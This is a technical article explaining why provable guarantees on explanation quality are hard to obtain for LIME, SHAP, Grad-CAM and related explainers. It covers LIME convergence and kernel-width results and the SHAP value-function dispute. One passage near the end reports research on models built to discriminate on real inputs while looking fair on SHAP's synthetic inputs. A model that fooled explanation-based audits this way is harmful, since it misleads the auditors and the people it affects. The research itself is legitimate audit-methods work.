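# Why theoretical guarantees on explanation quality are hard to obtain for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and other post-hoc explainers

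## What the three explainers produce and what a guarantee would say

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability of flu or a score for the label "dog". When the function is a deep neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees, nobody can tell by reading it why a particular input led to a particular output. A *post-hoc explainer* (*explainer* for short) is a procedure run on the trained model to answer that question. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are three popular explainers. Developers use explainers to debug models, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act already establishes a right to an explanation. So it matters whether an explanation is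 right. A theorem would be the most reliable way to find out, but such theorems are scarce.

Guarantees are hard to obtain partly because these explainers are applied after training. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting well, so the finished function need not have a short description. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods for language models can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because the models were not trained to support them.

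All three explainers are *local*, meaning they explain the model's output for one input. A *global* explainer tries to describe the model's behaviour on all inputs.

### What the user receives

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) returns a few features with weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The weights come from a *surrogate*, a simpler function that LIME fits to imitate the model near this patient. "Near" means within a *neighbourhood*, the set or distribution of altered inputs used to fit or judge an explanation. LIME's neighbourhood consists of copies of the input with some features removed, and the copies closest to the original count most in the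 fit.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. This kind of explanation is called a *feature attribution*, and LIME's list is one too. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, which is the best guess for someone who knows none of the features, and divide the difference between that average and the actual output among the features. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants an average score of 0.30 and gives one applicant 0.70. SHAP might then report +0.25 for income, +0.20 for years in the job and −0.05 for existing debt, which add up to the difference of 0.40. The property that the numbers sum to the output minus the average is called *completeness*. The average depends on a *baseline*, the reference input or distribution that stands for a feature being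 absent, so a different baseline can yield different numbers for the same model and applicant.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for image recognition, and returns a heatmap over the image for one chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet. It also shows only evidence in favour of the class, so a region that counts against "boxer" stays blank, whereas LIME would give it a negative weight.

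An explanation can also be a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) developed the *anchor*, an if-then rule that is sufficient for the output. For example, if a film review contains the words "not" and "bad", the paper's sentiment model almost always returns "positive", whatever the other words are. An earlier version of the work, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), compared an anchor with a LIME explanation of the same prediction, that a certain person earns no more than $50,000 a year. LIME produced a list of weights, while the anchor was the single condition that the person has no education beyond high school. A reader can tell at once which other people the anchor covers, but can't tell from the weights which other people the LIME explanation applies to.

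A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would flip the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the format. In a loan example from Wachter's work, given by REF, the United Kingdom's assessment of university research, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. If the change is the smallest that flips the decision, every smaller change leaves the decision as it was. But practical algorithms, as Günther and colleagues note, only search for some nearby input with a different outcome, and finding one implies nothing about the other nearby inputs.

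*Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) also lists prototypes (typical examples of a class), highlighted words in a text, and scores for human concepts, such as how strongly the presence of stripes affects the output "zebra".

### The form of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a proved statement that an explanation has a stated property for every model in a stated class. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $E(f,x)$ for the explanation, it has this form:

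$$\text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ and every } x,\quad E(f,x) \text{ has property } P \text{ up to error } \varepsilon.$$

The *model class* $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the model is assumed to belong to, such as linear functions or decision trees of a certain depth. Anyone proving a guarantee has to choose the class, the property, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and usually the neighbourhood on which to check the property.

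Anchors, for example, come with a guarantee close to this form. The class contains every classifier. The property is *precision*, the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the original. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95 per cent in their experiments. Because they estimate precision from samples, which can be unrepresentative, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

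Precision alone is too easy to achieve. A rule so specific that only the original input satisfies it is perfectly precise but useless, as Ribeiro and colleagues observed in their first paper on anchors, so they look for short rules that apply to many inputs. Most theoretical work aims at a broader property, *fidelity* (often called faithfulness), which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. There is no single measure of fidelity. For a surrogate, Bodria and colleagues compare its predictions with the model's. For a list of important features, they describe tests that delete those features and record how far the model's performance falls. An explanation could pass one test and fail the other. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the mathematical definitions across the literature and finds that papers use one term for different quantities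 and different terms for the same one. For example, different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

The other property that users care about is *understandability*, how well a person can take in and use an explanation. It is hard to define mathematically, so theorems often use a measure of size instead, such as the number of features on the list, the number of conditions in the rule, or the depth of the tree. These measures only approximate mental effort, since a rule with two obscure conditions may be harder to understand than one with four familiar ones.

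How useful a guarantee is can depend on the neighbourhood it covers. When Ribeiro and colleagues computed an anchor for a photograph of a zebra, they divided the picture into patches of similar pixels, kept the patches in the anchor, and filled in the rest from another image chosen at random. The model still returned "zebra" about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is accurate for these collages, which they acknowledge look nothing like real images. It supports their conclusion that the model does not need four legs or a head to recognise a zebra, but it does not give the rate at which the model would return "zebra" on real photographs that share those patches.

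Günther and colleagues show that the same gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes, can reveal more or less about a function depending on the model class assumed. For a linear function, the output and the gradient at a single point determine the function everywhere. If the class also includes functions that stay very close to a linear one but have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point reflects the local ripple and no longer helps to narrow down the overall behaviour. The reassuring results they cite for LIME and SHAP apply to the simple class, where each method recovers the coefficients of a linear model. The anchors guarantee can cover every classifier because it concerns something much narrower, the rate of agreement on sampled inputs.

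### Predictions have labels and explanations do not

Guarantees about a model's *predictions* are far easier to get. A finished model can be tested on 1,000 labelled examples that played no part in its training. If those examples are independent draws from the population on which the model will run, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within about 4.3 percentage points of the observed rate with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is the same for any model, from a two-line rule to a huge neural network. This is possible because somebody has recorded the right answer for each held-out example.

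No dataset records the right explanation. A hospital's records show which patients had flu, but not how much a headache should count in explaining a model's output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, says that a correct answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. That knowledge is what the explainer was meant to supply. The same review notes that explainers can give conflicting explanations of the same model and input, and without a label there is no direct way to tell which is wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also treats the lack of right answers as central to the problem.

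Anyone who can run the model can obtain one sort of label, the model's output on an altered input. LIME fits its surrogate to these outputs, so the surrogate's error on a given neighbourhood can be measured as precisely as one likes. It remains open whether this was the right neighbourhood and whether the surrogate reaches the right outputs through the right features. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which a focus on high fidelity proved misleading because rule-based explainers failed to retrieve all the features in the rule conditions as the number of features grew.

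Labels for predictions don't help to check the reasons behind them either. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, yet LIME's explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

As one substitute, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heatmaps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when each patch of the image is masked. Occlusion maps have the advantage of coming directly from the model's behaviour, but they are themselves explanations and depend on what replaces the masked patch. Agreement between the two maps is some evidence for both but doesn't prove that either is correct.

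Human approval is a worse substitute. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. A survey that Stefanowski describes suggests one way this could happen. In it, 148 people picked the best heatmaps for photographs of animals and said which parts of each animal ought to matter. For some animals, the picks correlated strongly with the expected parts, such as the elephant's trunk or the tiger's stripes. Those answers reflect how people recognise the animals, but the network may recognise them differently.

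For some kinds of model, a researcher can work out the true contributions from the formula, as *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) does. Those models are simple, so an explainer that does well on them may not do well on a deep network.

### Three difficulties

Even with all the labels one could wish for, three difficulties would stand in the way of a general theorem.

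Explainers return different kinds of objects, and a theorem needs a measure of error that applies to what they return. In the salary example, the error of LIME's list would be the difference between the surrogate's output and the model's. The error of the anchor would be the share of people who satisfy the rule but get the other prediction. One can prove a bound on either error, but it would not bound the other.

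Explainers also have different objectives. LIME approximates the model in a neighbourhood of an input, SHAP divides a total among the features, and Grad-CAM marks regions of an image. Even where LIME and SHAP both fit a linear function, they weight the altered inputs differently and get different numbers. Users also have different aims. In an example from Subhash and colleagues, a patient who wants to reduce a cardiac risk needs a list with no false positives, while a scientist studying a protein model would rather weed out false positives than miss a real interaction. Criteria can conflict even for a single type of explanation. Stefanowski lists the demands that researchers place on counterfactuals, including a small overall change, few altered features and a realistic result, and finds that many of them are poorly aligned or contradictory.

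An explanation that a person can understand usually departs from the model. If a thousand words each contribute a little to a prediction, the full list is accurate but too long to use, and a readable list of ten leaves out most of what produced the output. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network explains nothing to a human reader. Simple models avoid this conflict because, as Lundberg and Lee remark, a simple model is its own best explanation, but these are also the models for which people least need an explainer.

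## LIME: what can be proved about a local linear fit

Precise theorems about LIME are possible because it has an explicit objective and fits a linear surrogate by least squares, which is a well-understood procedure. For many models, mathematicians have derived the exact values its weights converge to. Most theorems about LIME concern what it computes, and only a few establish whether the result describes the model fairly.

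### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first divides the input into components that a person can recognise. In a text these are the distinct words, and in an image they are *superpixels*, contiguous patches of similar pixels. In a table of numbers they are ranges, such as an age between 30 and 45. The model may use a different representation, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.

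LIME then makes altered copies by removing components at random (deleting words or greying out patches) and runs the model on each copy. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which components are still present in the copy $z$. LIME fits a linear function $g$ of $z'$ to the model's outputs by least squares, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Suppose a sentiment model returns 0.9 for every copy of a review that contains "superb" and 0.2 for every copy that doesn't. The fitted weight of "superb" is then 0.7, and the weight of every other word is zero.

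Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple functions, in practice the linear ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model near $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

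$D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows.

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, so the method trades fidelity against understandability. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero when $g$ uses at most $K$ words or patches and to infinity when it uses more, which rules out any larger surrogate, however well it fits. Searching every set of $K$ components would take too long, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights. Because this selection is approximate, the explanation a user receives may not exactly minimise the formula.

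Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in the same 2016 paper that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They asked only for fidelity near the input, and gave two reasons why even that might fail. First, the components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone runs through the whole picture. Second, the model may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case no linear surrogate will be faithful. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

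### One step and three windows

A good fit depends on where one measures it. Take a model with a single numerical feature that returns 1 if $x>0$ and 0 otherwise, and explain its output at $x=0.1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the components and the fading weights, and fit an ordinary least-squares line on a uniform window that reaches a distance $h$ to either side of 0.1. For $h\ge 0.1$ the slope is

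$$\frac{3\,(h^2-0.1^2)}{4h^3}.$$

| Half-width $h$ | Window | Slope | Mean squared error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | about 2.81 | about 0.082 |
| 1 | −0.9 to 1.1 | about 0.74 | about 0.064 |

With $h=0.1$, the window ends at the jump, so the model is constant inside it and the feature appears to have no influence. With $h=0.2$, a quarter of the window lies beyond the jump and the fitted line is steep. With $h=1$, the window is five times as wide, so the same jump produces a smaller slope.

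Each slope is correct for its window. An engineer who knows that $x$ can drift by at most 0.05 should be told that the feature makes no difference, while one who expects drifts of 0.2 should be told about the jump. The measured fit doesn't determine which window to use. The window with a perfect fit misses the jump, and the line for $h=1$ has a smaller error than the line for $h=0.2$ although it follows the model less closely near $x=0.1$.

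LIME's width $\sigma$ corresponds to $h$, and there is no accepted rule for setting it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes it as particularly hard to tune when there are many features. The paper also reports that LIME has difficulty identifying the locally important features of a model that, like the step, is made of separate pieces.

### Convergence holds for almost any model

Because LIME chooses its altered copies at random, two runs on the same input give different weights. The differences shrink as the number of copies grows. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved this for linear models and a slightly simplified LIME. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the proof to the default software for tables of numbers and to every *bounded* model, one whose output never exceeds some fixed size. Any model that returns a probability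 is bounded.

The theorem has the form of a guarantee. Write $\hat\beta_n$ for the weights that LIME computes from $n$ altered copies. For every bounded model $f$ and every input within the range of the training data, there is a fixed list of weights $\beta^f$ such that, once $n$ is large enough,

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\lVert\hat\beta_n-\beta^f\rVert\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\eta .$$

The computed weights come within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the limit with any chosen probability below 1. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) also gives an explicit limit for text, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives one for images. The tabular and image proofs omit the step that cuts the list of weights down to $K$ components.

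"Large enough" can be very large. For an image with $d$ superpixels and outputs between 0 and 1, the number of copies that the theorem requires grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

where $\nu$ is again the width of the weighting, with $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The default is $\nu=0.25$, which makes the exponential factor alone about $6\times10^{27}$, while the software makes 1,000 copies by default. LIME does settle down much sooner than this in the experiments that Garreau and Mardaoui ran, so the bound is very loose. But it can't reassure anyone that 1,000 copies are enough for a particular photograph.

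Convergence also does not establish that $\beta^f$ describes the model correctly. The slope of the line fitted to the step function converges too, to 2.81 when sampling from the window with $h=0.2$ and to 0.74 with $h=1$. A million samples would estimate either slope to several decimal places but would not help in choosing between them.

### What the limit says about the model

For tables of numbers, LIME by default cuts each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. A component is "on" if the altered copy falls into the same bin as the original. When the weighting is very wide, the limit has a simple meaning:

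$$\beta^f_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid \text{feature } j \text{ in its original bin}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid \text{feature } j \text{ in another bin}\bigr]$$

A feature's weight is the model's average output when the feature stays in its bin minus the average when it leaves, with the other features varying at random.

In the limit, LIME therefore gives zero weight to any feature the model never uses. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for every bounded model. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's weight depends only on its own function. If the model is linear, each weight is proportional to the corresponding coefficient. In an experiment in the first paper, with ten features and the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, LIME gave non-zero weights only to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

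However, those two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 for coefficients of equal size. The constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on LIME's settings, so Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a weight. The constant can even be zero. When they changed only the width $\nu$, from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's weight vanished, although the model relied on that feature as heavily as before.

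The formula for the weights shows how this happens. In the simplified LIME of the first paper, the altered copies follow a bell curve centred on the mean of the training data, and the weighting pulls their effective centre towards the input. As the weighting narrows, this centre moves from near the mean to near the input. At some width, it may fall exactly in the middle of the input's bin. The feature then has the same average value inside the bin as outside it. A linear model therefore gives the same average output inside and outside the bin, so least squares correctly returns a weight of zero.

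In the default software, the number of bins can cause this cancellation for a linear model, though the width can't. Suppose the model is $f(x)=x_1$, the training data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input has $x_1=1$. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or −0.83 overall, so the weight is the difference, $2.5-(-0.83)\approx3.3$. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose average is 0, and the other four also average 0 overall. The feature therefore gets no weight, although it is the only one the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model with ten features, and changing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

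A user who sees a zero coefficient therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the feature, because the theorem about unused features shows only that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

Other widths can reverse the apparent direction of a feature's influence. On a model that Garreau and von Luxburg trained to predict wine quality, one feature seemed to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another. They therefore recommend wide settings and consider the default reasonable. However, a very wide setting gives every altered copy nearly the same weight, so the explanation is hardly local.

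The limiting explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in, so two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation even if the model behaves very differently at them. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. In the example with four bins, $x_1=1$ gives a weight of about 3.3 and $x_1=-1$ gives about −3.3, though the model has the same slope at both points.

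LIME can also attribute influence to a feature where the model is flat. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features with a single bump, and used LIME to explain inputs that were far from the bump but shared its bin along the first feature. LIME gave that feature a large weight because its default distance counts how many features fall in a different bin and ignores how far away those bins are. These false signals should be rarer with many features, since such alignments are less common.

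All of these results concern models simple enough that the limit has a readable formula. Nothing comparable exists for a deep network, and the results for simple models give little reason to expect LIME to do better on one. In the linear setting of their first paper, where LIME has the best chance of success, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the surrogate's output at the input generally differs from the model's, and the gap doesn't close as the number of copies grows.

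### Images and averaged gradients

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui began with a *shape detector*, a model that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, and LIME masks superpixels by painting them black, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a weight of 1 and all others 0.

If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, each gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the weighting is wide, or 0.125 for four superpixels. Yet masking any one of the four in the original image takes the output from 1 to 0. The weights are small because LIME masks each superpixel with probability one half, so in most of the altered copies some other part of the shape is already missing. The weight of 0.125 is a correct average over these half-masked images, but it is a poor guide to the effect of masking a single superpixel in the original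 image.

For a linear model with coefficient $\lambda_u$ at pixel $u$, the limiting weight of superpixel $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_u),$$

where $\bar x_u$ is the value that replaces the pixel when LIME masks the patch. The replacement plays the role of a baseline. By default LIME fills a masked patch with its own average colour, so a patch of perfectly even colour looks the same whether it is on or off. Its weight is zero even if the model depends on it.

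Garreau and Mardaoui used the formula to connect LIME with *integrated gradients*, an explainer that averages the model's gradient along a straight path between the replacement image and the original, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. Summing these products over a superpixel gives exactly the weight LIME would assign if the model were linear with those averaged slopes. For a smooth but nonlinear network, one might expect the two explainers to agree roughly.

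To test this, they compared the five highest-ranked superpixels from each explainer on 1,000 images per network. They scored the overlap as the number of shared superpixels divided by the number of distinct superpixels across both lists, so a random choice would score about 0.05. On small images, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.99 and a twelve-layer network 0.71. On large photographs, MobileNetV2 scored 0.43, DenseNet121 0.42 and InceptionV3 0.35. A score of 0.35 means that the lists typically shared two or three superpixels out of five. Agreement was well above chance for every network but weaker for the larger ones. The link disappears for a forest of decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere. The gradient and the integrated gradients are then zero, while LIME still returns non-zero weights.

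Garreau and Mardaoui measured only this overlap and did not assess the gradient sums as explanations.

### How much the explanation changes between runs

*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME and traces it to the random choice of altered copies, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues described the method in 2016 as fairly robust to sampling noise. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws, makes LIME return the same weights every time, but this only repeats one sample and doesn't reduce the error in that sample.

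The size of the problem varies widely. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and measured how closely the component rankings agreed between runs, with 1 meaning identical rankings. They also recorded the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

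| How LIME divides the page | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, the default for images | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC, another standard algorithm | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain grid of 16 squares | 0.975 | 0.51 |

Agreement rose with the number of altered copies, as the theorems predict, and was generally higher when there were fewer components to estimate. SLIC gave much steadier rankings than Quickshift, but its surrogate fit worse, so getting the same answer from a repeated run would tell a user little about fidelity. Even with the text boxes, the surrogate left more than 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

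Photographs can give steadier results. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, with the same superpixels each time, and found an agreement of 0.889 on a different measure, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). That figure covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, where agreement is likely to be highest.

LIME's stability also depends on the model being explained. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied LIME to classifiers of event sequences and found that it tended to be less stable on datasets with longer sequences. The correlation between stability and average sequence length was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out that a user who sees an explanation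 change can't tell whether the explainer or the model caused the change.

Sampling more copies reduces the variation, but slowly. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues already needed about ten minutes on a laptop to produce a single explanation for the Inception image network.

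More sampling cannot make up for badly chosen components. Many documents in the collection that Telnoff and colleagues used carry printed identification codes that differ by class. Earlier studies had found that networks use these codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages and found that LIME, with text boxes as components, ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The SLIC patches had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. More altered copies would have made the merged patch's weight more precise, but the code would still have been hard to find.

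## SHAP: axioms that fix the formula and the choices they leave open

A LIME user must choose the width of the neighbourhood, and a different width can reverse the sign of a weight. Lundberg and Lee wanted to derive SHAP from principles instead. They listed properties that a fair division of the output among the features should have, and used a theorem from game theory to argue that only one formula satisfies them. The formula's input is a table of numbers computed from the model, and there are several ways to compute it.

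### An average over orderings

The formula comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are features. A *value function* $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. This is the average output when no features are known and the actual output when all of them are.

A bank's model might have two features, income and job tenure, and an expected score of 0.30 when neither is known, 0.50 when only income is known, 0.40 when only job tenure is known, and 0.70 when both are known. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and job tenure then adds another 0.20. If job tenure comes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for income and 0.15 for job tenure, which add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.70 and 0.30.

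With $d$ features there are $d!$ orderings, and a feature's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the features before it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's least-squares fit returns these same numbers if one changes its weighting and drops the penalty on complexity. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features must get the weight

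$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

For four features, the weight is 0.25 for a copy that keeps one or three and 0.125 for a copy that keeps two. A copy with only one feature left therefore counts as much as a copy with only one missing, whereas LIME always gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of the method, uses this fit.

### What the uniqueness theorem settles

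Lundberg and Lee required three properties. *Local accuracy* is another name for completeness. *Missingness* gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the input. *Consistency* means that if a feature adds at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

Their theorem that only the Shapley formula has all three properties is wrong as stated. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, using the model $x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is independently 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0. One way to explain the input (1, 1, 1) is to credit each feature with what it adds in the fixed order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$. This rule has all three properties, but it gives almost all the credit to $x_3$, while the Shapley formula gives the features equal shares. The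 missing condition is *symmetry*, which requires equal values for two features that add the same amount to every set of other features. The game theorist H. P. Young included it in his 1985 theorem, but Lundberg and Lee dropped it as redundant.

With symmetry restored, the theorem guarantees that two people who accept the axioms and use the same value function will get the same numbers. It does not determine which value function they should use, or whether the numbers are the right ones for their question.

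*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) illustrates the second gap with a one-feature model, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Because 2 is the maximum, any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, yet someone hoping for a higher output might take the +2 as a reason to raise $x$. The +2 correctly accounts for the difference between this person's output and the average, but it does not predict what happens when $x$ changes.

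### Two ways to leave out a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so computing $v(S)$ means filling in the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the *observational* value function, which averages the model's output over cases that share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The *interventional* value function keeps the known values and draws the others from the whole population, whether or not they fit together:

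$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The two functions, which many papers call conditional and marginal, agree when the features are independent. The interventional average is much easier to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee used it as an approximation, and Kernel SHAP computes it. As a result, when features are correlated, the software's usual output differs from the quantity the paper defines.

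An example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it never uses $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1). The model outputs 1 for this input, and its average output is 0.5.

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Observational $v$ |
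|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Under the observational function, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, and each comes first in half of the orderings. Under the interventional function, $x_1$ still varies freely when $x_2$ is known, so $x_2$ adds nothing in either order.

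Both pairs of numbers add up to 0.5 and satisfy every Shapley axiom. The axioms require a zero only for a player that contributes nothing to $v$, and the observational $v$ depends on $x_2$ even though $f$ does not.

### The dispute over the value function

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional function on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The attributes may influence one another, but the numbers cause only the output, so one can change any of them without changing the rest. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set its value and let the others vary as they normally would. On this view, the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software was already right, and attempts to estimate the observational function more accurately make SHAP worse.

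Sundararajan and Najmi warn that observational values could mislead fairness audits. If a bank leaves a sensitive feature out of its model, that feature may still receive credit, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They tested this on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients and ten features, using a linear model that relied on only three. The other seven features still had nonzero observational values.

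They also found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten features identical values. With noise, no two patients share an exact measurement, so only the patient being explained matches on any feature. The first feature in each ordering then gets the whole difference from the average, and every feature comes first equally often. This failure comes from using the raw training data as the distribution. Counting nearby measurements as matches reduces it, but the values then depend on the cutoff chosen for "nearby".

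Critics object that the interventional function runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, it uses the model's output at (1, 0), which never occurs. This does no harm for $f=x_1$, but it does for $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$, which gives the same output on every real input because the bracket is always zero. The interventional values at (1, 1) become 5.5 and −5, while the observational values are still 0.25 and 0.25. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who warned of implausibly large values for highly correlated features. The training data does not cover such regions, so the model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. It can also be deliberate, as in work by Slack and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP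 generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Attributing importance to a feature the model does not use can also be useful. A lender that ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode closely correlated with it may still discriminate, and observational Shapley values can reveal this.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither function is satisfactory. The observational one requires a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ sets of known features, and it makes the values depend on which features one lists. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the model returns their product. At (1, 1), each gets a value of 0.5. If one adds a third column $C$ that copies $B$, the observational value of $A$ rises to 2/3, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. $A$ now appears four times as important as $B$, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

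Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the interventional function is appropriate. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model and would rather see credit spread over all the genes that carry the information.

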